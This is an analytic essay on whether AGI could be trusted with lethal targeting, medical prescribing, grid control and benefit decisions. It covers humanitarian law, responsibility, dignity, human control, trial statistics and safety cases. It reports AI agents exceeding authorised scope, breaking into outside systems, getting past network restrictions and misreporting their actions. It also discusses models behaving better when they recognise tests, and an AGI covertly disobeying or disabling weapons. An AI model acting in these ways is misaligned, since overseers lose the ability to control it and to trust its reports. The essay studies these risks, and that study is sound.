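Three duties in international humanitarian law depend heavily on judgement during a fight: distinction, proportionality and precautions in attack. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes this law, applies each duty to autonomous weapons in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026).

Distinction means attacking only combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting, and soldiers gain protection once they surrender or are too badly wounded to fight. A soldier who puts down a rifle and raises both hands may move almost exactly like one about to lift the rifle and fire. A white flag is also ambiguous, because some states treat it as surrender and others as a request to talk. Protection can also depend on intent. A civilian who steals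 weapons from a base to sell them remains protected, while one who steals them for the enemy is a lawful target during the theft.

The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Suppose a radar stands next to a block of flats. Destroying it may bring a large advantage on the night of an air raid, when it would guide missiles against the attacking aircraft, but very little once the raid is over. The expected harm to the residents could be the same in both cases, yet only the first strike might be lawful. The attacker also has to count foreseeable indirect harm, such as a hospital losing power. The law gives no formula for comparing military advantage with civilian harm, so someone has to judge whether the harm would be excessive.

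Precautions in attack include doing everything feasible to verify the target, choosing weapons and methods that reduce civilian harm, and calling off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. Attackers must also warn civilians where circumstances permit. If a family walks into a truck park while a missile is on its way, and the crew can still steer it into an empty field, they must do so. The ICRC adds that a weapon's speed does not excuse an attacker from taking these precautions. An army may have to choose a weapon that a person can stop, if using it is feasible, over one that strikes too fast for anyone to intervene.

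### Objections about ability

The ICRC's doubts about machines start with how current autonomous weapons work. These weapons fire when their sensors detect something that matches a general target profile, such as the shape and heat of a tank. The person who switches one on does not know what will trigger it, or exactly where and when, and so has to judge in advance that every strike it might make would be lawful. This is very hard when the targets are people, whose legal status can change within seconds.

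The imagined AGI would not depend on a fixed profile. It would see the soldier's hands go up, and it would know more about the situation than the commander did when she sent it out. The ICRC's claim that only humans can reliably assess such context is about ability, and the assumed trials would have refuted it. The same goes for the ICRC's worry that such weapons could leave no survivors because they would keep striking soldiers already wounded or surrendering. An AGI could recognise these soldiers and hold its fire, although an armed drone would still need someone to come and take the prisoners.

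A legal objection would remain even if a machine understood context. The ICRC points out that some duties apply expressly to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and concludes that only human beings can fulfil them. It also holds that using a weapon whose output nobody can understand, predict or explain is like firing blind. A machine with excellent judgement could still be that opaque. Scharre, who reads the law more loosely, said in his talk at the Carnegie Council that the laws of war govern effects on the battlefield and do not specify that a human must make targeting decisions.

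Commanders cannot fully predict what a good lieutenant will do, just as they cannot fully predict an AGI, yet sending her out is not considered firing blind. The law treats the lieutenant as a person with her own duties and the AGI as a weapon, so whoever uses the AGI must take responsibility in advance for every strike it makes. Better judgement by the AGI would not change that classification, but states could change it by agreement, so the legal argument cannot settle whether they should.

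### Arkin's case and the risk to civilians

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, has long argued that machines could obey the laws of war better than people. A robot does not get tired, frightened, angry or vengeful. It also has no need to protect itself, so it can wait for a suspicious figure to shoot first. Arkin cited a 2006 US Army survey in which about a tenth of soldiers and marines in Iraq admitted mistreating civilians. That figure includes needless damage to property as well as hitting and kicking, so it is weak evidence about unlawful killing, but it does show that training and discipline do not prevent all misconduct.

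Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, made a related argument in 2021. He expected autonomous weapons to misidentify targets less often than people and therefore to cause fewer deaths. He called this a hypothesis, and said there was a moral imperative at least to pursue it. Testing it would require two figures:

share of civilian deaths avoided = m × k

Here m is the share of civilian deaths that misidentification causes, and k is the fraction of those deaths that the machine would prevent. If m were 50% and k were 60%, the machine would prevent 30% of civilian deaths. Better identification would not save people who die near a correctly identified target. Estimates of m depend largely on armed forces' own investigations, which can miss deaths that nobody reports. No figure for k exists, because nobody has built the machine. Not all past cases support Work's position, since automation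 contributed to the Patriot shootdowns of 2003.

Countries might also attack more often if each attack killed fewer people. Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, warns that weapons that keep a country's own soldiers out of danger make it politically easier to go to war. Even if an AGI's good judgement about individual targets halved the civilian deaths in each attack, total civilian deaths would still rise by half if its owner attacked three times as often.

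Reducing total deaths might still be unfair if it put some people in greater danger to save others. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, examine this with an example adapted from the philosopher James Lenman, in which each of 20 million people starts with a 1 in 500,000 risk of dying.

| Policy | Who faces what risk | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | All 20 million: 1 in 500,000 | 40 |
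| E | All 20 million: 1 in 1 million | 20 |
| F | 19 million: 1 in 19 million; the other 1 million: 1 in 100,000 | 11 |
| G | 10 million: none; the other 10 million: 1 in 1 million | 10 |

A policy can save more lives than an alternative but make a million people five times as likely to die as before. Another policy might leave everyone safer, though some gain more than others. Simpson and Müller argue that autonomous weapons could resemble the second policy. The side using them would remove its own soldiers from danger, and civilians on the other side would face less risk than they would from a human army. Simpson and Müller require the risk to those civilians to be lower than with an all-human force and as low as technology allows.

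Simpson and Müller's argument is persuasive for a war that would happen anyway. But if a war happens only because machines have made it easier to wage, civilians face more risk than they would have in peace.

### The responsibility gap

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an intelligent aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It has understood the situation perfectly. Perhaps it decided that guarding prisoners would cost too much. If a pilot had done this, a court could try the pilot for a war crime. Sparrow asks whom it could try instead, and reasons as follows:

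1. To fight justly, an army must be able to hold someone responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. It cannot fairly blame the programmers, because a machine that learns can make choices they neither predicted nor controlled.
3. It cannot fairly blame the commander, because orders influence such a machine without determining what it does.
4. It cannot blame the machine, because blame involves the possibility of punishment, and a machine cannot suffer.
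5. It is therefore wrong to use such machines in war.

Sparrow supports the first premise by saying that an army which takes no responsibility for killing its enemies treats them like vermin, and that the families of the dead are entitled to know who killed them and why. He compares the machines to child soldiers, who are too independent for their officers to control fully but too immature to take the blame.

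Simpson and Müller use the same comparison against him. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children in Uganda and neighbouring countries. Simpson and Müller see no gap in responsibility there, because Kony and his lieutenants are responsible for the killings. Anyone who gives a dangerous task to someone unfit for it is negligent and responsible for the result.

This reply is strongest when the machine is unreliable. A commander who sends out an untested robot resembles Kony, but one who sends out an AGI with a record as good as her best officer's has not been negligent. For that case, Simpson and Müller compare the weapon to a bridge. If engineers build a bridge to a proper standard and a flood expected once in 300 years destroys it, people may die without anyone being to blame. They think that no one could be to blame for the rare failures of a well-made weapon either,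 provided the two conditions on civilian risk hold.

Sparrow's aircraft, however, did not malfunction. It chose to kill prisoners, and most people would want the army to do more than explain its engineering standards. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible. They propose that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do. Volunteering partly answers Sparrow's complaint that punishing the commander would be unfair, but it does not make the volunteer guilty of the bombing, much as a guarantor can pay a debt without having borrowed the money.

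The fourth premise is also open to challenge. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that robots able to draw moral distinctions should also be able to respond to blame. Sparrow has a good answer. A machine that could really suffer punishment would have moral claims of its own, so its destruction would matter as a soldier's death does. Sending it to war in a soldier's place would then defeat the purpose.

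The army could still investigate the bombing, compensate the families and withdraw every copy of the AGI. That might do more to prevent another such bombing than jailing one pilot would. The families would still have no guilty person to hold responsible, which is a real loss. But if the AGI would save many other civilians, it is hard to see why that loss should outweigh their lives. This gap in responsibility is a better argument for naming a responsible officer and paying compensation than for a ban.

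### Dignity and the decision to kill

Asaro, a philosopher of technology, holds that people have a duty never to delegate the decision to use lethal force to a machine. The legal scholar Christof Heyns, who had been the UN's expert on extrajudicial executions, reached a similar conclusion. Heyns (2017) explains that even when people remain in the wider decision-making loop, an autonomous weapon determines whom to attack and when. In his view, a person who dies this way has been treated as an object and had no human being to appeal to. The argument has three premises:

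1. Nobody may take a life without considering whether killing is legitimate in that particular case.
2. Only a human being can give that question the consideration a life deserves.
3. When an autonomous weapon attacks, no human being has considered the case.

On this view, it is wrong to let the machine decide, even if it picks the same targets a careful officer would. Officials make the same point. According to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026), an ICRC expert said that such weapons reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations", and the UN secretary-general has called them "morally repugnant".

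The main difficulty for the argument from dignity is that ordinary weapons are open to the same objection. A gunner who shells a trench 20 kilometres away knows nothing about the people in it and gives them no chance to plead for their lives. Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, tries to distinguish autonomous weapons from accepted ones by the attitude their use expresses towards the enemy. A reply, also titled *Robots and Respect* (2016), calls that difference illusory. Sharkey (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, lists several other critics who doubt that dignity is a sound basis for the case against these weapons.

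Defenders can answer that the gunner at least decided to shell that trench at that moment. That difference is real, but it is small if the gunner had only a set of coordinates. Asaro's standard, which requires a human determination "in each and every case", would rule out much accepted warfare if armies applied it to every person a shell might hit.

The imagined trials do not refute the second premise, because it is not about accuracy. But if the AGI makes fewer mistakes, defenders of the argument face a hard choice between dignity and saving lives. Suppose that human crews would wrongly kill ten villagers during a campaign and the AGI would wrongly kill five. Choosing the crews for the sake of dignity would mean five more deaths, and the villagers might reasonably object. Dignity matters more when the death tolls are close or when the machine is used to hunt particular people, and it matters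 very little when the target is an incoming missile.

### Whether a machine can act for reasons

The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser put forward two further arguments in 2015. The first concerns rules:

1. Good moral judgement cannot be written down as a complete set of rules.
2. A machine can only follow rules of that kind.
3. So a machine cannot have good moral judgement.

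The second applies even if the machine always makes the right choice:

1. Whoever kills in war should do it for the right reasons.
2. A machine does not act for reasons at all, because it has no beliefs or attitudes about what matters.
3. So there is something wrong with letting a machine kill.

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser illustrate the second argument with a racist soldier who fights in a just war. He kills only lawful targets, but he joined up because he hates the enemy's ethnic group. Most people feel that something is wrong with sending him, although his actions are the same as a good soldier's. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser treat the argument as a reason against autonomous weapons that other reasons can outweigh. They accept that such weapons might be justified if the weapons behaved much better than people.

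AGI badly weakens the argument about rules. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser had in mind machines skilled in a narrow field. A trained model does not work through a written list of moral rules, any more than it works through a list of facts about wagons and bombs. It still runs a program, but that does not mean it makes moral judgements by following a rulebook. If trials showed that it judged as well as the best officer, the argument's conclusion would be false.

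The first premise would still make those trials difficult, because testers can't write a complete answer key for good judgement if nobody can write down its rules. They would have to ask panels of experienced officers and lawyers, who would sometimes disagree.

AGI does less to weaken the argument about reasons. An AGI could cite a girl's age as its reason for not shooting, and testers could confirm that her age changed its decision. Some philosophers would accept that as acting for a reason. Others would say that the machine has to care about the girl. Jenkins and Purves (2016) find it plausible in *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI* that robots will lack capacities, such as empathy, that human moral decisions require. No behavioural test can settle this, just as none can settle whether Searle's room understands Chinese.

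*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects both this argument and Sparrow's. It argues that it is incoherent to suppose a machine makes genuine decisions but bears no responsibility for them, and that the people who design and use the weapon make the real decisions. This account fits a narrow system, whose designers chose each category and threshold, better than it fits an AGI, whose makers may never have imagined the case it faces.

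The racist soldier is also less troubling than he first appears. Much of the unease about him comes from the fear that he will shoot someone he shouldn't when nobody is watching, and the thought experiment removes that fear for the AGI. The remaining unease is a sense that killing ought to weigh on someone, which is close to the argument from dignity.

### A machine that can refuse an order

An AGI that interprets its orders could also decide not to carry one out, so proving that it has good judgement would not guarantee that it will obey. AI Impacts' *Machines and Moral Judgment* argues that machines which are both generally intelligent and good must make their own moral judgements. If this is right, a developer who wants a machine with good judgement must accept that it might refuse an order.

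Armies expect people to refuse some orders. A soldier has a duty to disobey a manifestly unlawful order, such as an order to shoot prisoners, and "I was following orders" is no defence in court. An AGI that would carry out any order would therefore fall short of the best officer. It would also remove the restraint that Gubrud saw in soldiers' reluctance to fight senseless wars.

One argument against letting an AGI refuse orders is that most of its refusals could be mistakes. Suppose commanders give 10,000 orders, of which 10 are unlawful. If the AGI refuses nine of the unlawful orders and 1% of the lawful ones, it wrongly refuses about 100 orders, and more than nine in ten of its refusals are mistakes. One of them might leave a ship undefended. The figures are invented, but the pattern holds whenever unlawful orders are rare and the system is not almost perfect at recognising lawful ones.

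If every unit runs the same model, all of them could also refuse orders at once, and the developer that trained the model would have had more influence over the war than the elected government. Copies of an AGI could do this without any discussion, whereas a human mutiny needs many people to reach the same decision and take the risk together.

An AGI that disagrees with an order to attack is much less dangerous if it declines to fire and tells a superior than if it pretends to comply, disables a weapon or attacks a target of its own choice. An armed force could reasonably want an AGI that objects openly, does nothing else, and leaves the next step to people. A named officer could then override the objection and take responsibility for the attack, which would also narrow Sparrow's responsibility gap.

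The override has a weakness, because a commander who wants a massacre will use it. Requiring the agreement of a second officer or a military lawyer outside her chain of command would help, but would cause delay. When an enemy missile is ten seconds away, there is no time to get that agreement or a commander's decision, so the AGI would need permission in advance to defend the ship. There usually is time before a planned attack on a village, so it would be good for the AGI to refuse an unlawful order to attack it, as long as the AGI refused openly and took no further action.

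### The Red Cross, campaigners and governments

The ICRC (2026) aims to prevent the use of the most unacceptable autonomous weapons, not to ban them all. Its position paper calls for a treaty that would prohibit weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and weapons that target people. Armies could use other autonomous weapons only within limits on the targets, the area, the duration and the number of strikes, and only where no civilians are present. A person would have to supervise them and be able to switch them off.

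The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026) calls for two additions to a draft text that states were then discussing. One would prohibit weapons that a person's presence, proximity or contact can trigger. The other would restrict targets to military objectives "by nature", such as tanks, warships and radars. These seldom stop being lawful targets between the weapon's activation and its firing, whereas a bus carrying troops when the weapon is activated may be carrying civilians when it fires. The ICRC draws on the treatment of landmines, which it regards as crude autonomous weapons. Most states have banned mines that a person sets off, but no comparable ban covers mines meant for vehicles.

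Much of ICRC's case rests on the limits of present machines, which the imagined AGI would overcome, but some of its objections would still apply. ICRC warns that police forces, criminals and armed groups could acquire weapons that target people, modify them and misuse them. An AGI's good judgement would be little protection if whoever captured it could retrain it or remove its safeguards. ICRC (2022) also objects on ethical grounds to "substituting human decisions about life and death with sensor, software and machine processes".

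Campaigners have generally asked for more. Human Rights Watch (2014) called for a ban on developing, producing and using fully autonomous weapons, which it defined as weapons that select and fire on targets without meaningful human involvement. It repeated the demand in a 2016 statement quoted in Reason's *Killer Robots*, an opinion piece against a ban. The ban on development would be the hardest part to reconcile with the thought experiment, because nobody could find out whether a machine judged well without building it. Campaigners could answer that once such a weapon exists, somebody will use it whether or not it has passed its trials.

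Governments that favour autonomous weapons mostly argue that existing law is enough and that the technology can save civilians. In a 2018 paper for the same UN expert group, the United States listed possible humanitarian benefits, including more accurate strikes, better awareness of civilians nearby and less need to return fire immediately in self-defence. This argument is close to Arkin's and open to the same doubt about the number of attacks. The Russian military has gone further. Scharre told the Carnegie Council that it envisions fully robotic units capable of independent operations, though he added that exactly what this means is unclear.

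These governments still accept a role for human judgement. In 2019 the UN expert group, which works by consensus, affirmed that human judgement is essential for autonomous weapons to comply with the law. American policy on such weapons also calls for human judgement over the use of force. The disagreement is about when a person must exercise it. A government can say that an officer exercised judgement by sending the weapon out, while Asaro would require a judgement about each killing.

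### Meaningful human control

Campaigners' answer to this question became "meaningful human control". Goose, writing for the campaign in *The Need for a Preemptive Prohibition on Fully Autonomous Weapons*, said there must always be such control "over targeting and kill decisions". The word "meaningful" excludes a person merely pressing a button when a light comes on. On most accounts, the person must know what the weapon will do and what is around the target, have time to think, and be able to stop the attack.

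If the AGI has better judgment than a human reviewer, requiring the reviewer to approve each strike can make the results worse. Suppose the AGI proposes 1,000 strikes, of which 20 are wrong. The reviewer stops 10 of those 20 but also blocks 3% of the 980 sound strikes, which is about 29. The number of mistakes rises from 20 to about 39, counting the 10 wrong strikes that go ahead and the 29 sound ones that are blocked.

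The reviewer prevented 10 wrongful attacks but also blocked 29 lawful ones, so the review is still worthwhile if a wrongful attack is more than about three times as bad as a missed lawful one. A person with worse judgement than the machine can therefore be a useful check, provided that person can stop attacks but cannot order ones the machine has advised against. Review is harder to justify in missile defence, where blocking one sound shot may let a missile sink the ship.

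The review helps only if automation bias does not lead the officer to approve everything. An officer who rarely judges targets herself may also lose the skill to do so.

People can also exercise control before an attack. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for human control in 2018. The system must respond to the relevant people's moral reasons, and its actions must be traceable to at least one person who understood its abilities and accepted responsibility for using it. An AGI could meet these conditions without asking permission for each shot. A commander could specify the operation's purpose, area, hours and kinds of target, and how much risk to civilians she would accept. The AGI would apply her instructions and report any case they did not seem to fit.

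That arrangement would satisfy many people who want control for the sake of good results. It would not satisfy Asaro, because the commander still would not have considered each person the AGI killed. A state that takes his objection seriously but also wants the machine's better judgement could let the AGI attack missiles and unoccupied vehicles by itself, and require both the AGI and an officer to agree before any attack on people. The state would sometimes lose a lawful target while the officer decided.

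## Medicine, infrastructure and the proof needed before delegating

Mistakes by hospitals, power companies and government agencies can also kill or ruin people. These institutions usually have more time than a warship's crew to correct an error, and they can try a system on real cases without waiting for a war. Their experience shows roughly how much evidence an institution can collect before it delegates, and how far that evidence falls short of proof.

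### Prescriptions and triage

In January 2026 Utah launched a pilot in which an AI chatbot made by Doctronic renews prescriptions. The chatbot asks patients questions to check for side effects, drug interactions and changes in health. It can renew 192 drugs, from vitamins to blood thinners, for up to 90 days. It may not prescribe anything new, change a treatment or renew controlled drugs.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic Final Agreement* (2026) divides the pilot into phases. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews each prescription renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, the system sends each renewal directly to the pharmacy and a doctor reviews it afterwards. From then on, doctors review only 5 to 10% of renewals each month. After seven months the pilot was still in its first phase, so Utah had not yet delegated the decision to the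 system.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the first five months, as judged by the company's own doctors. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. For the rest, the doctor wanted more information and a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two approved the renewal 97% of the time. When the system declined to renew, doctors thought it was too cautious in 31% of cases.

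The 3% that neither doctor approved does not measure harm. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* reports that clinicians agree with the system as often as they agree with each other, which makes it hard to define a mistake. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents but no robust evidence of benefit. Outside testers had found weaknesses that someone could exploit deliberately. In April, the state's medical licensing board, which learned of the pilot only after it had started, called for its suspension.

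General-purpose models already give medical advice that no doctor reviews. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, partly to advise people how urgently they need care (triage). In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) gave it 60 written cases, varying details such as the patient's race and sex to get 960 answers. In 33 of 64 answers about clear emergencies, ChatGPT Health recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department.

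Those 64 answers covered only two conditions, a worsening asthma attack and a dangerous complication of diabetes, and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 mistakes. The asthma answers mentioned that carbon dioxide was building up in the patient's blood, an early sign of failing breathing, but gave reasons to discount it. There were no such mistakes in 128 answers about four textbook emergencies, including stroke. The study therefore shows a serious weakness that a high average score could have hidden, but not that ChatGPT Health misses half of all emergencies.

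Other triage tools have done better. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a review of earlier studies, reports that the tools underestimated urgency at rates of 2 to 17.2%. None of the studies reported a serious adverse event due to AI triage. General models may also catch emergencies that fixed rules miss. In *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, ChatGPT and Gemini recognised all five emergencies. The rule-based checker of Britain's National Health Service referred one of them for a phone call with a nurse, but five cases are too few to rank the systems.

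A Utah patient harmed by a prescription renewal can still sue Doctronic, because its agreement with the state leaves legal remedies in place. The state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against Doctronic as long as the company keeps to the contract, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that Doctronic has malpractice insurance that holds the system to the same standard as a doctor. The agreement also makes the company fully responsible for monitoring and operating the system. The State of Utah lists updated terms and conditions to clarify liability among its improvements to the pilot.

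An AGI could do much more than renew a prescription. It might notice that a patient's new cough is a side effect, switch the drug, order a blood test and cancel another doctor's prescription. Each of these powers would help some patients but introduce a kind of mistake that the renewal pilot has never tested. By contrast, the system in a newer Utah pilot by Nolla Health issues first prescriptions for acne creams but can choose only from treatments that people approved in advance, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

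### Power grids and nuclear plants

Machines already make the fastest decisions on a power grid. Relays disconnect a faulty line in a fraction of a second, and software adjusts the output of power stations every few seconds to match demand. A nuclear plant's protection system automatically shuts down the reactor when a reading such as pressure leaves its permitted range. General-purpose models have been used for less critical work. For example, Pacific Gas and Electric announced in 2024 that its Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California would use one to search technical documents.

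On 28 April 2025, many separate machines acting automatically helped to black out mainland Spain and Portugal. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, traced the collapse to rising voltage. Generators disconnected automatically to avoid damage, but some of them had been helping to hold the voltage down, so their loss pushed it higher and caused more generators to disconnect. More than 2,000 megawatts of generation disconnected in under half a minute, and the rest of the system collapsed within seconds.

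Spain's government blamed the grid operator for scheduling too few power stations that could control voltage, and also blamed power companies whose plants had not controlled it as required. Both rejected the blame. Nuclear law is meant to avoid such disputes. Under the main international conventions, the operator of a nuclear plant is liable for an accident even if a supplier's equipment was at fault. Victims therefore know whom to sue, but a company that supplied an AI control system under such a rule would have less reason to be careful.

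An AGI would add little to a power-grid relay that has to act in a twentieth of a second. It could do more in planning the next day's operations, for example by detecting that too few power stations would be available to control the voltage. Engineers keep a reactor's protection system simple so that they can check what it will do in every condition, which nobody can do with a large model. A plant could let an AGI adjust routine operations while the simple system kept the ability to shut down the reactor.

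### Benefits and court rulings

Many governments use computers to calculate benefits and select claims for fraud checks. Australia went further with its Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019. The system took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months and claimed benefits for the other six appeared to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, so they received a demand for repayment.

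Australia's Federal Court found in 2021 that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people through the Robodebt scheme. The government reached settlements over the errors, and in 2025 agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation. Robodebt averaged people's incomes using simple arithmetic, not AI. An AGI would probably have recognised that many people on benefits have irregular earnings, and could have asked for payslips. But the responsible department's own lawyers had already questioned in 2014 whether averaging was lawful, so an AGI that raised the same concerns might not have stopped the scheme either.

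Courts have delegated less. Software in many American courts estimates how likely a defendant is to return for trial, but a judge decides whether to release the person. In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran asked GPT-4o, a language model, to decide a war-crimes appeal that other researchers had already given to 31 US federal judges. Versions of the case varied the precedent and how sympathetic the defendant seemed. Precedent strongly affected the model's rulings and sympathy did not, while the judges responded to sympathy rather than precedent. Their rate of upholding the conviction differed by 45 percentage points between the more and less sympathetic defendants.

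Whether the model looks like a better judge than a human depends on whether one puts consistent rules ahead of room for mercy, and a more capable model would not settle that disagreement. The usual remedy for a judge's error is an appeal to a higher court, but a general system good enough to replace trial judges could probably replace appeal judges too. If both courts used the same model, an appeal would do little to correct errors.

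### How many clean trials are enough

Before delegating any of these tasks, an institution would want to know how often the system fails badly. Suppose every decision has the same probability p of a serious failure, independently of the others. The chance of n decisions in a row without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians commonly reject any value of p that would give the observed clean run a chance of less than 5%. The highest value they can't reject satisfies

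(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With one decision per patient, perfect results in Utah would support these limits:

| Decisions without a serious failure | Upper limit on the failure rate, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 100 (first stage of the Nolla pilot) | 3% |
| 250 (first phase of the Doctronic pilot) | 1.2% |
| 1,250 (first two phases of the Doctronic pilot) | 0.24% |
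| 300,000 | 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000 |

A pilot that handled 100 cases a day would need more than eight years to reach 300,000. A single failure would raise the number of cases needed to about 474,000. No pilot of this size could come close to showing that Doctronic's system is "infinitely safer than a human doctor", as one of the company's founders claimed, according to Becker's Hospital Review.

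Some tasks need less proof than others. A failure rate of 1% may be tolerable for acne cream, since a patient who gets a rash can stop using it. For launching missiles or shutting down a city's power, one failure in 100,000 could be too many, and nobody can stage the 300,000 realistic trials needed to test for a rate that low.

Even a very long run without failures can mislead, because the formula assumes that trials are independent. ChatGPT Health's 128 correct answers about textbook emergencies would put its failure rate below 2.3%. But they came from only four conditions with minor variations, so they are good evidence only about those conditions.

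Real cases can also differ from the test cases. Suppose a system passes 300,000 ordinary cases, but 1% of real cases are unusual ones that the testers left out, and it fails on a tenth of those. Its real failure rate is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000, which is 100 times the limit of 1 in 100,000 that the trials seemed to establish. In war, an enemy would look for the unusual cases. Updating the model causes a similar problem, because the old trials tested a different system.

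The formula doesn't protect against a system that recognises tests and behaves better during them. Needham and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), asked models to tell test transcripts from real ones. The best model rated a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation 83% of the time, compared with 92% for human judges. A model that recognises a test won't necessarily behave differently, but if it does, running more tests of the same kind makes the misleading result look more precise without correcting it.

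One partial solution is to run the system on real cases while people still make the decisions, then compare its choices with theirs. Because the cases are real, the system has fewer clues that it is being tested. Evaluators still need a reliable way to find out who was right, and they can't learn from this comparison how patients, criminals or enemies will respond once the system's decisions are carried out.

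### Errors that share a cause

A machine that makes fewer mistakes than people can still do more damage if its mistakes come all at once. Suppose a group of hospitals makes 100,000 triage decisions a year. People who are wrong 1% of the time make 1,000 mistakes, and a machine that is wrong 0.1% of the time makes 100. If staff can correct up to ten mistakes a day, they can correct nearly all the human ones, which happen about three times a day. If the machine's 100 mistakes all happen on one day, 90 go uncorrected.

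A triage system that underrated asthma might do well for most of the year and fail badly on a day when many people have attacks at once. In November 2016, a thunderstorm and a high pollen count in Melbourne sent thousands of people to hospital with breathing trouble in little more than a day, and ten people died.

Shared errors have one advantage, which is that developers who find the fault can correct it in every copy, whereas 1,000 human mistakes may each have a different cause. Buying models from several companies also helps, but only partly, because different models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues report that on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

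A fault on one server cost the American trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012. According to a 2013 order by the Securities and Exchange Commission, a technician had installed new trading software on only seven of the firm's eight servers. On 1 August 2012, the eighth server ran old code that kept sending orders to the market after customers' orders had been filled. It turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes.

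People were on the loop throughout and could intervene, but they didn't understand the fault well enough to help. Before trading began, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error, and nobody acted on them. While trying to stop the losses, staff removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked correctly, which made all eight run the old code.

Knight's fault was obvious within minutes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) warns that more general and autonomous systems may instead fail through sustained patterns of behaviour that are hard to detect, interrupt or reverse. A system that gave slightly wrong advice unnoticed for a year could do more harm than one that failed for 45 minutes.

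### Ability, reliability and authority

Ability means a system can do a task, and reliability means it does so nearly every time. Staying within its authority means it does only what someone has permitted. If Doctronic's system raised the dose of a patient's blood-pressure drug, the change might be medically right, but the system would still have exceeded its authority. The patient's doctor might have had a good reason for the lower dose.

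Greater ability doesn't guarantee that a system will stay within its limits. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra was better at completing complex tasks but worse at respecting users' limits, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. It sometimes continued tasks without asking permission. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) adds that in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. OpenAI shelved the model in September 2026 partly for these reasons. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

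Agents from several laboratories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, exceeded their authorised scope in 2026, and some entered outside organisations' systems. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* lists Australia's public health insurance system among those that OpenAI's agents broke into. Part of the difficulty is that users want agents to be persistent, because an agent is of little use if it stops at every obstacle. But an agent that never stops will eventually do something that nobody allowed. Jain told the *Wall Street Journal* that the right balance is hard to find.

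Ordinary tests can miss this problem if they score only whether the agent finished the job, because they will count an unauthorised shortcut as a success. Testers also need records that the agent can't alter, in case its own account is wrong. Limits outside the model are more dependable than its good behaviour. The Doctronic pilot, for example, blocks the dispensing of controlled drugs, whatever the AI recommends. But such limits can have gaps, and Digital Trends reports that another OpenAI agent got through one in the company's network restrictions.

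### Staged deployment and safety cases

Utah's pilots use staged deployment, which gives a system more freedom as evidence builds up. This limits how many people an unknown fault can harm at first, but doctors then review a smaller share of cases just as the number of patients grows. If they review a random 10% of renewals, a fault has to occur about 22 times for them to have a 90% chance of seeing it at least once, since 1 − 0.9²² ≈ 0.90. If they review 5%, it has to occur about 45 times. A company's plans can also differ from the agreed terms. The agreement requires doctors to review every renewal in the second phase, but Fierce Healthcare describes the company's plan for that phase as a 10% sample.

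Delegating in stages works well when people can repair the early mistakes, as when a doctor telephones a patient who received the wrong pills yesterday. Where a mistake could cause irreparable harm, such as a reactor accident, the early stages have to give the machine only decisions that people can reverse.

When trials alone can't provide enough evidence, a developer can combine their results with other evidence in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used them, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers use them to explain why they think a system is safe enough.

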